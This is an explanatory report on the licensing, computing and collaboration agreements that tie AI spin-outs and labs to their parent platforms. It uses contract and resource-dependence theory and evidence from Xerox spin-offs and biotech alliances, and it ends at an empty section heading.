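# Licensing and collaboration agreements between AI spin-outs and their parent platforms

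## What an AI spin-out is and what it signs with its parent

An AI spin-out is a legally separate company built on people, technology or a business that came from a larger company. The larger company is its parent, whether or not it still owns any shares. The new company can separate on paper fairly easily by registering, appointing a board and issuing stock. But to build and sell AI models, it also needs very large amounts of computing power, patents or existing models to start from, data, and a way to reach customers. Often the parent or another platform owns these. A platform is a large technology company that supplies computing, distribution or models on which other firms build. A spin-out can therefore have its own board and shareholders and still be unable to train, release or sell a model without another company's consent.

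OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was in roughly this position with Microsoft, its investor and cloud supplier. In October 2025 the two companies signed new terms. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft would no longer have a right of first refusal over its computing, meaning the right to take the business before OpenAI could give it to anyone else. OpenAI could also now release some open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone may download) and offer US national security customers access to its models on any company's cloud. The announcement doesn't list the old limits, but it is fairly safe to infer from words like "now" and "no longer" that they affected how OpenAI trained, released and sold its models.

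### Subsidiaries, staff-founded companies and independent labs

AI spin-outs differ a good deal in who owns them. Some are subsidiaries, separate companies that a parent controls, usually by holding enough votes to choose the directors. Kling AI, the video-generation business of the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, is an example. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company, is harder to classify from public descriptions. *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (Observer, 2026) calls it "Alphabet-backed", which doesn't establish that Alphabet controls it. However, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, is also chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

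Other spin-outs begin when senior staff leave and the parent backs them. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, started Discovery Loop with three Google colleagues in 2026, and Alphabet joined its $1.2 billion first funding round, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*. Google also supplies the company with cloud and computing capacity, according to PYMNTS's *Google’s Longtime AI Strategist Leaving to Launch Own Company* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

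Contracts also tie some independent labs to platforms. OpenAI is not strictly a spin-out of Microsoft, because it did not start there. Anthropic is a mixed case because former OpenAI researchers founded it, but its platform partners are Amazon and Google. These labs are relevant because they sign much the same kinds of contract as spin-outs, and their owners are separate enough from the platform to distinguish the contract's effects from those of ownership.

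It is hard to see how a contract with the parent affects a subsidiary's decisions. Suppose a parent licenses its models to a subsidiary for drug discovery only, and the subsidiary later drops a plan to move into new materials. The licence would explain the decision, but so would a phone call from the directors the parent appointed, or the managers' awareness that the parent sets their pay. The parent also has little reason to sue over the contract when it can replace the board. While the parent holds the votes, a decision that went its way is therefore weak evidence that the contract was the cause. The contract still lets outside shareholders see what the subsidiary owes and is owed, and it may outlast the parent's ownership.

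Ownership also complicates the other cases, though less. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI's for-profit company after the October 2025 deal. A shareholder with a stake that size cannot normally outvote the others, so where OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement, the reason was more likely a contract.

### The agreements

A technology licence is permission to use something, such as a patent, code or a trained model, that its owner could otherwise stop others from using. The owner keeps ownership. A parent can license technology to its spin-out, and a lab can also license technology to a platform. Microsoft, for example, has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032.

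Exclusivity is a promise to deal with nobody else. The owner of a technology who grants an exclusive licence agrees not to license it to others, while a non-exclusive licence leaves the owner free to do so. Microsoft (2026) announced in April 2026 that its OpenAI licence would become non-exclusive. Exclusivity can also cover a sales channel, as when a lab agrees to sell only through one company's cloud. Many licences are exclusive only within a field of use, meaning the purposes for which the licensee may use the technology.

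Some universities publish the terms they offer spin-outs, so their licences can show how the parts of an agreement work together. Carnegie Mellon University (2026) offers founders a standard deal. For patented technology, the university takes 5 percent of the company's shares if the licence is non-exclusive and 6 percent if it is exclusive. After a royalty-free period of up to three years, it also takes 1 percent of sales under a non-exclusive licence or 2 percent under an exclusive one. On $10 million of yearly sales, exclusivity therefore costs the company $100,000 more a year, plus the additional percentage point of equity.

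The exclusive licence also sets milestones, including a finished business plan, a first funding round, first commercial sales and minimum revenue in the first five years. If the company misses them, the university may make the licence non-exclusive or end it. The university says this avoids a "dead" licence, where a failing company holds technology that somebody else could use. A corporate parent may want the same clause to protect its own business, since unlike a university it may compete with its spin-out.

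A joint research agreement commits each side to put people, data or equipment into a shared project and sets out who may use the results. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint work on new chips is the kind of project that needs one. Under a computing contract, a lab buys processing capacity, often years in advance. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

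Under a transitional services agreement, the parent temporarily keeps running services the new company cannot yet run for itself, such as payroll or the office network. Carnegie Mellon offers a similar arrangement. A spin-off can use up to 400 square feet of university space, with utilities and certain other services, for one year in exchange for an extra 1 percent of equity, or for two years in exchange for an extra 2 percent.

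A commercial distribution agreement sets out who sells the product and through which channel. For example, OpenAI's products ship first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. A shareholders' agreement gives an investor rights beyond the vote that comes with a share, such as a board seat, a veto, or the right to buy new stock first. Carnegie Mellon's deal includes the right to buy enough of any new issue of common stock to keep its ownership percentage, and to join in when other holders sell.

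These agreements tend to come as a package. The staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies held shares and revenue rights alongside what the FTC called "consultation, control, and exclusivity rights". The labs also had to spend large sums on their partners' cloud services, according to *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. When one company is a lab's investor, supplier and sales channel, the lab has to consider how renegotiating one agreement would affect the others.

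### Dependence, leverage and exit cost

A lab depends on a platform to the extent that it needs something from the platform that it could not readily get elsewhere. Its outside option is what it would have if the relationship ended. Its exit cost is the money, time and capability it would lose by leaving. Leverage is the ability to change another party's decision by threatening to withhold something that party needs.

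In a hypothetical case, a lab plans to buy $100 million of computing a year from a platform for two more years. A rival supplier would charge $110 million a year, and moving would take $40 million of engineering work and four months without training. Staying would cost $200 million and leaving $260 million, so the exit cost is $60 million, in addition to the four-month gap. If the platform is free to change its terms, it can demand up to $60 million more before leaving becomes cheaper, and more still if the gap would let competitors get ahead. It could also ask for early access to the lab's next model instead of money.

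If the contract fixes price and supply for both years, the lab is just as dependent as before, but the platform has almost no leverage until renewal because it has no right to withhold anything. Dependence gives the stronger party leverage only when that party can credibly refuse. The platform also stands to lose $200 million of revenue in this example, and a lab that is a large enough customer can make threats of its own.

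None of this shows that anyone made a threat. A company holds a right if a contract grants it, but showing that the company used the right takes a record of it changing a decision. Carnegie Mellon's guidelines allow the university to take exclusivity away from a company that misses its milestones, but they don't record a case where it did. Likewise, the FTC's summary of what the cloud companies obtained is, by itself, only evidence of rights they held.

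A right can constrain a lab even if the platform never uses it. Managers who expect a refusal may never make the request, leaving no record of the clause's effect. But not every right on paper constrains the lab, since a platform may never enforce a clause if doing so would damage a company it partly owns. To show that a right made a difference, one must identify a decision the lab wanted to take and find some record that it did otherwise because of the clause.

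### Why both sides sign, and how many labs there are

For the labs, the main reason is computing. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* puts it at typically well over half of a neolab's spending. "Neolab" is investors' word for a start-up that puts long-term AI research ahead of early profit. Radical argues that guaranteed computing capacity over several years is now harder to get than capital. The firm invests in many neolabs, including Discovery Loop, and has an interest in making the field look exciting, but its claim is easier to believe because a venture fund is admitting that venture money is rarely enough. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) lists access to data and a tolerance for prolonged losses as further advantages for incumbents.

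Founders who leave because they dislike the parent's systems may still use them. Sanjay Ghemawat, one of Discovery Loop's founders, told the Wall Street Journal that research needs very different infrastructure from the kind Google built for search, advertising and consumer apps. In *Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop*, Dean listed building the company's own infrastructure among its early tasks, but Google is supplying computing.

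Parents and platforms get a paying customer, a share of any success and sometimes the use of the spin-out's technology. They may also want to keep a connection with researchers who are leaving anyway, which they can do by investing in them and selling them computing. Tech.eu's *DeepMind alumni start dozens of European startups in last 18 months* (2026) reports that about 112 former DeepMind staff had launched a start-up in the previous 18 months or were believed to be launching one.

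Looser terms can suit the platform too. According to Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025), the October 2025 deal gave Microsoft an opening to hedge its AI bets with other partners. The platform is often also a rival. The FTC noted that Microsoft, Amazon and Google all develop their own AI models, so each has reasons to want its partner to succeed and reasons to want that success to be limited.

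Estimates of the number of new labs vary. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reports that The Economist found 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35 percent had released anything commercial, so most had little or no product revenue to pay for computing. Radical counts more than 40 labs and $40 billion over three years. The researchers and investors quoted in Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* generally believe the number is "in the dozens".

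The pace of funding is less disputed than the number of labs. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years before ChatGPT appeared, and Radical estimates that the neolabs raised about seven times as much in a single year. More than 40 of the neolabs' founders came from DeepMind. Neither The Economist's figures, as Singh reports them, nor Radical's distinguish labs that have a contract with a former employer from labs that only hired its people, so the number of new labs is a poor guide to how common such contracts are.

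## Why a contract can give power without ownership: the theory

A parent may have power over a spin-out without owning a controlling stake. Economists trace this power to two difficulties with contracts. Companies often have to spend money on a relationship before they know how it will turn out, and nobody can write a contract that covers everything that might come up. Sociologists start from the simpler idea that whoever controls something you need has power over you. The theory is decades older than today's AI labs, and its examples include printing presses, a coal mine and a yacht, so it needs some adapting to apply to AI companies.

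### Hold-up

Hold-up means using a partner's sunk investment (money it has spent and can't get back) to extract better terms after both sides have signed. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explain it with a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running it costs $1,500 a day and the press itself costs $4,000 a day, so the owner breaks even. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500, so once the press is in place, the publisher can claim that business is bad and cut its offer to just above that, taking nearly $2,000 a day from the owner. The paper called this the appropriation of quasi-rents, and Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, later called it "hold-up".

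The press owner can also take advantage of the publisher. A newspaper loses a lot if it can't print, so the owner can invent breakdowns or maintenance costs and ask for more than $5,500. Going to court may not help much, because the publisher may give in rather than risk delays during the case. Klein and colleagues observe that newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally don't. They suggest this may be because a book can wait for another printer.

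A lab is like the newspaper if it has written its training software for one platform's chips and can't tolerate a gap in training, and more like the book publisher if it could move to another cloud in a week. Fear of hold-up alone can lead companies to invest less in anything specialised to their partner, or to pay for standby facilities they would not otherwise want.

The economist Oliver Williamson made a similar argument in the 1970s. According to the summary in Grossman and Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), he argued that separate companies are likely to behave opportunistically when there will be large gains to divide later and their contract doesn't make the division clear.

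### Decisions the contract leaves open

Grossman and Hart thought this explanation was incomplete. If a press owner and a publisher would cheat each other as separate companies, it isn't obvious why they would stop once one bought the other. They argued that a purchase changes who decides the matters the contract doesn't cover. For example, if a publisher orders a fixed number of copies and then wants another print run that the contract doesn't mention, whoever owns the press decides whether to print it.

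They call a power listed in the contract a specific right. Residual rights of control are the power to decide everything else about an asset, and whoever has them is the owner. The owner can still hand over particular decisions by contract. In another of their examples, a power station burns coal from the mine next door and needs coal that suits its boiler. It could buy the mine or sign a contract that lets it choose where to dig. The contract is reasonable if the power station knows in advance which decision will matter. Buying the mine makes more sense if many different decisions might matter and listing them all would cost too much.

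Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, describes ownership of an asset as "a bundle of decision rights". A platform can use a contract to take a few of these rights from a lab, such as the right to choose where it buys computing, and leave it the rest. This power is limited to what the drafters thought of. For example, a platform with a veto over new cloud suppliers may have no say if the lab decides to build its own data centre.

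Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, reduce ownership to one power, the ability to exclude other people from an asset. This helps explain how a platform can have power over a lab it doesn't own. The platform owns the data centre that the lab's researchers need for their work, and it can decide whether they may keep using it when the contract runs out. The economist Patrick Schmitz describes this approach, which builds on incomplete contracts, as the leading answer in modern economic theory to why some transactions take place inside firms and others in the market.

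Owning the lab would still give the platform more power than a contract does. Hart and Moore point out that an owner can dismiss one person and keep everyone else, while a company with only a contract has to either stop dealing with the whole firm or accept it as it is. If a platform with only a contract dislikes the lab's head of research, it can't stop working with her without also giving up the lab's models and fees.

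### A bargaining example

Grossman and Hart's model has two stages. Each company first makes investments that are too complicated, or too hard for a court to check, to put in a contract. Later both can see how things stand, and they negotiate. Each ends up with what it would have had without a deal, plus half of whatever the deal adds:

lab's share = lab's outside option + ½ × (value of the relationship − both outside options)

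The equal split is an assumption, though Grossman and Hart expected their results to hold for many other splits.

Suppose a lab and its parent can create 100 together. Without a deal, the lab would get 45 and the parent 10, so working together adds 45. If they split this gain equally, the lab gets 67.5 and the parent 32.5. Now suppose a second supplier offers the lab computing, which raises what the lab would get without a deal to 55. Working together then adds only 35, and the lab's share rises to 72.5. The lab gets 5 more because it could leave on better terms, even though it stays with the parent and they still create 100 together. It would therefore pay up to 5 to keep the second supplier available, although this adds nothing to the two companies' combined income.

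If the lab in the first case could make an improvement that cost 6 and added 10 to the value of the relationship but was useless anywhere else, the two companies would split the extra 10 when they bargained. The lab would pay 6 to gain 5, so it wouldn't invest, and together the companies would miss out on a net gain of 4. If the lab could take the improvement with it when it left, its outside option would also rise by 10, so its share would rise by the full 10 and it would invest.

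| Case | Value together | Lab's outside option | Parent's outside option | Lab gets | Parent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 45 | 10 | 67.5 | 32.5 |
| Second supplier | 100 | 55 | 10 | 72.5 | 27.5 |
| Improvement that only works inside the relationship (before its cost of 6) | 110 | 45 | 10 | 72.5 | 37.5 |
| Improvement the lab can take with it (before its cost of 6) | 110 | 55 | 10 | 77.5 | 32.5 |

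The lab's gain from an improvement is half of what it adds inside the relationship plus half of what it would add outside. Grossman and Hart remark that this is strange, because the two sides always reach a deal, yet the outcome without one still counts for half of the investment decision. The lab also doesn't need to be able to take everything, since the investment already pays if the improvement would be worth more than 2 to the lab elsewhere.

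Hart and Moore show that the problem gets worse when more people have to agree. In their example, a chef can spend 100 learning to cook meals that are worth 240 to a tycoon, but only on a particular yacht. If the tycoon owns the yacht, he and the chef split the 240, and the chef's 120 covers the cost of learning. If the skipper owns it, the skipper has to agree too, so they split the 240 three ways. The chef would get only 80, so he doesn't learn. By the same logic, a lab that needs permission from both a patent owner and a cloud supplier has less reason to invest than one that needs it from a single company.

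### Who should own an innovation

*On the Management of Innovation* (Aghion and Tirole, 1994) applies this reasoning to research. In its model, as set out in slides from a course at the Collège de France, a research unit chooses how much effort to make and a customer chooses how much to invest, and both choices affect the chance of an innovation. The two then bargain over the proceeds, and their bargaining power depends on who holds the control rights. To compare possible owners, one works out the effort and investment each would lead to, and then the expected value of the research. Hart and Moore explain that ownership should generally go to the side whose investment matters more.

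The side that would gain more from ownership may not be able to afford it. Suppose that giving the research unit ownership would make it 35 better off and the customer 15 worse off. The unit should be willing to pay up to 35, and the customer should accept anything over 15. But if the unit has only 5 in cash and can't borrow, the customer will keep ownership and the overall gain of 20 will be lost. *The Management of Innovation* (2017) reports a laboratory experiment on the theory with 576 participants. Ownership affected investment and the division of revenue as predicted, but communication between the two sides eased the problem of limited cash.

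A new spin-out could easily be in the research unit's position when it negotiates its first licence, since it may have no revenue while the parent owns the patents. The comparison fits a well-funded spin-out such as Discovery Loop less well.

Aghion and Tirole also used their model to explain why companies share the cost of research. In the bargaining example, if the parent paid half the cost of the improvement that only works inside the relationship, each side would spend 3 and gain 5. This works only if the parent can check that the lab spent the money on the improvement.

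### Influence without a threat

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it, or P(ab) = D(ba). A party is more dependent the more it wants what the other controls, and less dependent the more easily it can get it elsewhere. Emerson defined power as the resistance a party could overcome, so it exists even if nobody tests it. Pfeffer and Salancik built on his idea in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the main statement of resource dependence theory. According to the study notes *Resource Dependence Theory*, the premise is that organisations need resources that others control, and this can influence how they behave.

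In one of Emerson's examples, two children have only each other to play with until one makes another friend. The child left with a single playmate starts to say yes more often, and the other slowly comes to dominate, even if neither understands why. Something similar could happen to a lab if its platform began backing a rival lab.

Emerson also thought the weaker side might change what it values, so that giving way hurts less. A lab's researchers could gradually lose interest in work the parent won't support. An outsider would then see two companies that agree, and would find it very hard to tell whether they would have agreed anyway.

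Hart and Moore give an economic reason for the same sort of behaviour. People who need an asset act partly in its owner's interest because they expect to bargain with the owner again and this strengthens their position. A year before its computing contract comes up for renewal, a lab might therefore choose research that is useful to its parent's products, without being asked.

A lab may also avoid a project because it expects the parent to stop it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). A boss who knows little about a proposal will usually approve it, for fear of picking something worse, so a well-informed subordinate can have real authority without formal authority. Most of their examples come from inside organisations, but they note that a contract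 can also allocate the right to decide.

In their model, a subordinate who might be overruled searches less hard for good projects. Let b be the value to a lab of its favourite project, E the chance that the parent knows enough to choose for itself, and β the share of b that the lab gets, on average, if the parent chooses. Finding its favourite project is worth (1 − E)b to the lab if the parent has the final say, and (1 − βE)b if the lab does. If b is 10, E is 0.6 and β is 0.5, these values are 4 and 7. A lab that had to spend 5 on early experiments to find the project would run them only if it had the final say.

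So the parent's right to refuse can stop a project that the parent never hears about. The parent may also learn less about the lab's other work. Aghion and Tirole show that when a boss and a subordinate want very different things, the subordinate can benefit from keeping the boss poorly informed. A subordinate who can't be overruled doesn't have this reason to withhold information.

### Why the parent may hold back

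The parent sinks money too. If it builds a data centre around one lab's needs, or a line of products on the lab's models, it is in the press owner's position. At the starting point of the bargaining example, a break-up would cost the lab and the parent 22.5 each, so it isn't clear that the parent's threat to leave is any more believable than the lab's. On Emerson's account, equal dependence doesn't remove power, because two parties that badly need each other may each have a great deal of influence over the other.

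Reputation can also restrain a parent. A platform that could extract an extra $60 million from a lab should not do so if it would lose $100 million of future business as a result. Klein and colleagues thought this was a major reason why contracts work at all, and cited research by Stewart Macaulay showing that businesses very rarely rely on legal sanctions. The argument should apply fairly strongly to a large cloud company, because it has many customers who might hear about bad treatment.

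Concern for reputation doesn't always restrain a company, though. Klein and colleagues point out that a company has less reason to behave well when it knows a deal with a partner will be their last, unless it has a reputation to protect with others. Reputation is also a weak restraint when nobody can tell what happened. Customers would notice if a platform tripled a lab's prices, but they could hardly know whether a lab got its chips late because of a real shortage. And if a platform thinks that a few months' lead in AI is worth a fortune, the risk of losing some cloud customers may not stop it from mistreating a lab.

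The argument I find hardest to dismiss on the parent's behalf is that restrictions can make investment possible.

 

In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy substantially all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years. Klein and colleagues explain that Fisher needed expensive stamping machines, and the exclusivity clause prevented General Motors from threatening to go elsewhere once Fisher had paid for them. The clause would also have let Fisher overcharge, so the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6 percent. Demand then grew far more than expected, General Motors came to think the price was too high, and Fisher refused to put its plants next to General Motors' own. General Motors had owned 60 percent of Fisher since 1919, though the Fisher brothers seem to have stayed in control, and it bought the rest in 1926. Other economists have since disputed this account, and the case concerns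 machinery rather than technology.

The same logic applies fairly well to technology. Suppose that, at the starting point of the bargaining example, the parent could give the lab access to an unreleased model. Access would add 10 to the value of the relationship, but it would also raise the lab's outside option by 16, to 61, because the lab could use its new knowledge elsewhere. The parent would not share the model, because its share would fall from 32.5 to 29.5. If the licence stops the lab from using that knowledge elsewhere, the parent's share rises to 37.5 and the lab's to 72.5, and both do better than with no sharing.

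A broad restriction could also stop the lab from taking its own improvements when it leaves, in which case the lab wouldn't make the investment of 6. A clause that covered only the parent's technology would avoid this, but the lab's improvement may be hard to separate from that technology if the lab built it on the parent's model. How much a restriction costs the lab therefore depends a lot on its exact wording.

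### What one would expect to see

If Klein and colleagues are right, we should expect companies to rely on ordinary contracts when a lab's software and equipment are easy to use elsewhere, and to move towards common ownership as those assets become more specialised. We should also expect that one side will usually demand new terms after the other has made a commitment that is expensive to reverse, and that labs that foresee such demands will pay to keep their software working on more than one cloud.

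In Grossman and Hart's model, the two sides always reach a deal and the harm comes from investments they never made, so there should be fewer visible disputes. A lab that gains the right to leave with its improvements should invest more in them, even if it stays. It should also get better terms when it has another supplier, whether or not it uses that one. Aghion and Tirole's work on innovation implies that spin-outs short of cash can be expected to give up rights that richer ones keep, even when they do most of the research.

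Their work on authority suggests that parents will keep control of decisions they know a lot about, such as those close to their main business, and leave less familiar ones to the lab. Labs that need consent are likely to propose fewer projects the parent dislikes, and to share less about early research when the two companies' aims are far apart. Emerson's account implies that a lab will give way more often when its parent finds other partners, and will respond by looking for other suppliers or joining forces with other labs.

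A lack of open conflict is weak evidence either way. A better test is to look for a change in the lab's alternatives that neither company caused, such as a new chip supplier entering the market. Studies of spin-offs and alliances can sometimes approximate this test. If dependence was holding the lab back, its contract terms or its choice of projects should change afterwards. They should change much less if reputation was already protecting the lab, and in that case platforms with many labs as customers should also treat those labs better than platforms with only one do.

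## What studies of spin-offs and research alliances have measured

Researchers can't assign parents to spin-outs at random, so they compare companies that kept close ties with companies that didn't, or contracts signed in good times with those signed in bad times. Most of their data come from the 1980s and 1990s, from industries such as photocopiers and drugs, when young companies usually lacked money more than computing power. The studies are still useful because they test whether a smaller company behaves differently, or gets different terms, when a larger one has power over it.

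### Spin-offs that stayed close to the parent

Thirty-five technology companies came out of Xerox's research centres between 1979 and 1998. Xerox mostly left the early ones alone. Later it set up an internal venture fund, and eventually it kept only the companies it thought fitted its strategy. Chesbrough (2003), in *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies*, compared Xerox's spin-offs by who governed them. Those with a higher share of venture capitalists on the board tended to do better financially, and those with a Xerox insider as chief executive tended to do worse. His interviews suggest this was because spin-offs under Xerox's practices looked for uses of their technology close to Xerox's own business, while those under outside investors looked beyond it.

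This could happen without any contract or threat. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom (2002), in *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation*, argue that a successful business model narrows the search for different models for later technologies. Someone who had spent a career at Xerox might seek Xerox's kind of customer even if Xerox had no say. The performance figures can't separate the effects of habit from those of control, and with so few companies, one or two very large successes could account for much of the difference.

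Semadeni and Cannella (2011), in *Examining the performance effects of post spin-off links to parent firms*, studied 142 companies that left their parents between 1986 and 1997. In each of these spin-offs, the parent gave its own shareholders the shares of a subsidiary. The study related the parent's continuing oversight and ownership to the new company's stock market performance. Some links to the parent helped, but companies with too many links did worse, so the study doesn't support a simple rule that a spin-off should cut its ties. Share prices are also an awkward measure, because investors could see many of the links from the first day and allow for them in the price. Later returns would then show only what surprised investors.

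In his doctoral dissertation, *Leaving the Corporate Fold*, Semadeni (2003) examined more directly whether the parent changed what the new company did. He counted the strategic, financial and institutional actions that managers took after the separation in 176 spin-offs from the same years. The parent's shareholding and the presence of its officers on the board made no difference to how likely managers were to act, but strategic actions were less likely when the chairman came from the parent.

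That looks like influence, though it may not have been harmful. Strategic actions were associated with a lower return on assets, so a chairman who discouraged them may have helped the company. The apparent influence could also be due to chance, because Semadeni tested many relationships. His two samples cover the same years and probably share many companies, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

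### The selection problem

All of these comparisons are weakened by the fact that parents, founders and investors choose how close the company stays to its parent, probably based partly on how well they expect the company to do.

Suppose a parent has 100 spin-offs, half of them strong and half weak. Strong ones succeed 60 percent of the time and weak ones 20 percent, whatever the parent does. The parent worries about the weak ones, so it puts a director on the boards of 40 weak companies and only 10 strong ones. Of the 50 companies with a director, 14 succeed (8 weak and 6 strong), or 28 percent. Of the 50 without one, 26 succeed, or 52 percent. A researcher who couldn't tell which companies were strong to begin with would conclude that the parent's directors nearly halve the chance of success, even though they have no effect on it.

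The Xerox results could easily contain this kind of error. Venture capitalists look for companies that might grow fast, so their presence on a board is partly a sign that the company already had good prospects. Spin-offs that couldn't attract them may have been more likely to have a chief executive from Xerox.

Selection can also make close ties look more beneficial than they are, if the parent stays closest to the ventures that matter most to it and these are also the best ones. In *Biotech-Pharmaceutical Alliances as a Signal of Asset and Firm Quality*, Nicholson, Danzon and McCullough found that venture capitalists and the stock market valued biotechnology companies substantially more highly after their first alliance. They interpret the alliance as a signal that raises investors' opinion of the firm, because a large drug company has chosen to work with it. If so, the alliance may have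 revealed the company's quality rather than improved it. Both kinds of selection can affect the same sample, and then even the direction of the error is unclear.

Researchers can control for size, age and industry, but not for what a parent knew privately about a spin-off's prospects. The more convincing studies therefore look at contract terms, or at outside changes that neither side caused.

### What a weak balance sheet costs

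Biotechnology has the best data on contract terms, because small research firms have relied heavily on large drug companies for money. In 1998 the small firms raised $6.2 billion through alliances with drug companies, three times what they raised from private and public share sales combined. *The Control of Technology Alliances* (Lerner and Merges, 1998) studied 200 alliances from 1980 to 1995, some with drug companies and some between two biotechnology firms, and counted how many of 25 control rights went to the company that was paying. These included the rights to manage clinical trials, own the patents, delay scientific publications and take a board seat.

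The right to shelve a project, one of the rights on the list, was very common. For each of the other 24 rights, between 86 and 100 percent of the alliances that gave it to the paying company also let that company shelve projects. The count doesn't measure how often companies used the right to shelve.

Richer research firms gave away fewer rights. The correlation between a research firm's total assets and the number of rights its partner received was −0.21, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. In one of the regressions, an extra $100 million in assets was associated with about 0.8 fewer rights. This effect is small, since even Repligen, whose assets were above average, had only $41 million when it signed an alliance with the drug company Eli Lilly in 1992. The regressions also explained only about 5 or 6 percent of the variation in the number of rights. But the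 result held when Lerner and Merges allowed for the year of signing, left out rights that tended to appear together, and controlled for earlier dealings between the two companies.

One result in Lerner and Merges's study fits Aghion and Tirole's argument that a research firm without cash may lose control that it should have. Other results fit the model less well. More patents were associated with more rights for the paying company when the research firm was poor, and with fewer rights when it was well funded. This made Lerner and Merges question whether companies design alliances to maximise their joint value.

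A count of rights also gives each right equal weight and leaves out the price, so a firm that seems to have given up a lot of control may have been paid well for it. Repligen kept control of manufacturing in its deal with Lilly, but it accepted a royalty of 5 percent of the sales price, lower than the two companies had first planned. In return, Lilly agreed to buy the drug from Repligen at about 15 percent of the sales price, which was more than Repligen expected manufacturing to cost.

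In one of Lerner and Merges's case studies, a company desperate for money gave its partner about as much formal power as a partner can get, but the partner couldn't direct the research. In January 1978 ALZA, which developed ways of delivering drugs, had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it took in. It signed with the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, which received 80 percent of the votes, eight of eleven board seats, control of the joint board that approved research projects, and the right to block any other alliance. Even so, ALZA's researchers went around Ciba-Geigy's middle managers or ignored their instructions. After frequent disputes, Ciba-Geigy agreed in November 1981 to end the alliance and sell back its shares.

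Money was not the only likely reason for those terms, so the selection problem arises even within this single case. ALZA's leaders had managed research poorly through the 1970s, which gave Ciba-Geigy reason to want control regardless of ALZA's finances.

In early 1991 the managers of ImmuLogic, which worked on allergy drugs, feared that a drug company would drag out negotiations until ImmuLogic was nearly out of cash, and then ask for concessions. To avoid this, they sold shares to the public in May, which in the terms of the bargaining model improved ImmuLogic's outside option before negotiating. In December they announced an alliance with Marion Merrell Dow in which ImmuLogic kept an equal role in planning the American marketing.

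### Alliances signed when capital was scarce

ImmuLogic could do this because investors were buying biotechnology shares in 1991. In other years they weren't, and a small research firm has almost no influence over whether they do. A good test needs a change in the firm's alternatives that comes from outside the firm, and changes in the stock market come close to that.

Lerner and Tsai (2000), in *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?*, studied the performance of 200 biotechnology agreements from 1980 to 1995. Agreements that were signed when firms could raise little outside equity and that gave the corporate partner most of the control were significantly less successful than the rest. The two sides were also disproportionately likely to renegotiate these agreements if financial markets later improved. In the published version, Lerner, Shane and Tsai (2003) add that small firms seem more likely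 to fund research through alliances when public financing is weak.

Selection could explain the poor results. Strong firms can often wait for a better market, so the ones that sign in a bad year may be weaker on average, and they may be the same ones that give up control. The renegotiations are harder to explain that way. If a drug company had control because it was the better judge of the project, a rise in biotechnology shares would be no reason to change the contract. If it had control because the research firm was short of money, the firm would probably ask for some control back once it could raise money elsewhere. The renegotiations are probably the best statistical evidence that a party's alternatives affect its contract terms, although they don't identify any particular clause that made a project fail.

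### When young companies accept a powerful partner

A start-up with several offers can turn down a dangerous partner. In *Swimming with Sharks*, Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt (2008) examined when young firms take money from an established company instead of a safer investor such as a venture capital fund. The "sharks" are corporations that have what a start-up needs but might take its technology. The researchers followed 701 American technology ventures, which had raised their first funding between 1979 and 1995, through 4,077 funding rounds up to 2003. They also interviewed founders and investors.

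Corporations invested in about one in five funding rounds, and 55 percent of the ventures had a corporate investor in at least one round. Only 2 percent had one in every round. Spin-offs of established companies were more likely than other ventures to take corporate money.

Ventures tended to accept corporate investors when they needed a lot of money or manufacturing facilities. An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much companies differ) in the size of the funding round raised the probability of a corporate investor by 10 percent. The same increase in the need for manufacturing facilities raised it by 4 percent. The need for marketing had no significant effect in the main analysis, perhaps because a start-up can get help with sales without giving up shares. One venture, for example, let a blue-chip company resell its product but gave it neither a board seat nor stock.

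Self-protection also affected whether ventures took corporate money. They did so more often in later rounds, when their technology and plans were harder to steal or redirect, and in industries where trade secrets worked well. The effects were 4 percent for timing and 2 percent for secrecy. Strong patents made no significant difference, possibly because patents disclose the invention to competitors. Local law may also matter. *Swimming with sharks in Europe* (Colombo and Shafi, 2016) repeated a related American study in Europe to see how a different institutional setting affects legal defences.

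The measures are rough. Katila and colleagues used the size of a funding round to indicate how much money the venture needed, but a large corporate investment also makes the round bigger. Their figures for manufacturing and secrecy covered whole industries, not individual companies. Later timing may reflect the corporation's caution as much as the founder's, since the corporation also learns more about a venture by waiting, as the researchers acknowledge.

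In the interviews, some investors described their influence openly. One said that its venture unit had given it "leverage in negotiating contracts with the startups we have invested in", as well as a say in product development. Many corporate investors preferred not to have a board seat, because a director owes duties to the start-up that can conflict with the corporation's interests. Counting board seats would therefore miss any influence they had. Some venture capitalists advised young companies to avoid corporate money until they were strong enough not to become the corporation's development arm.

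### From drugs and copiers to computing

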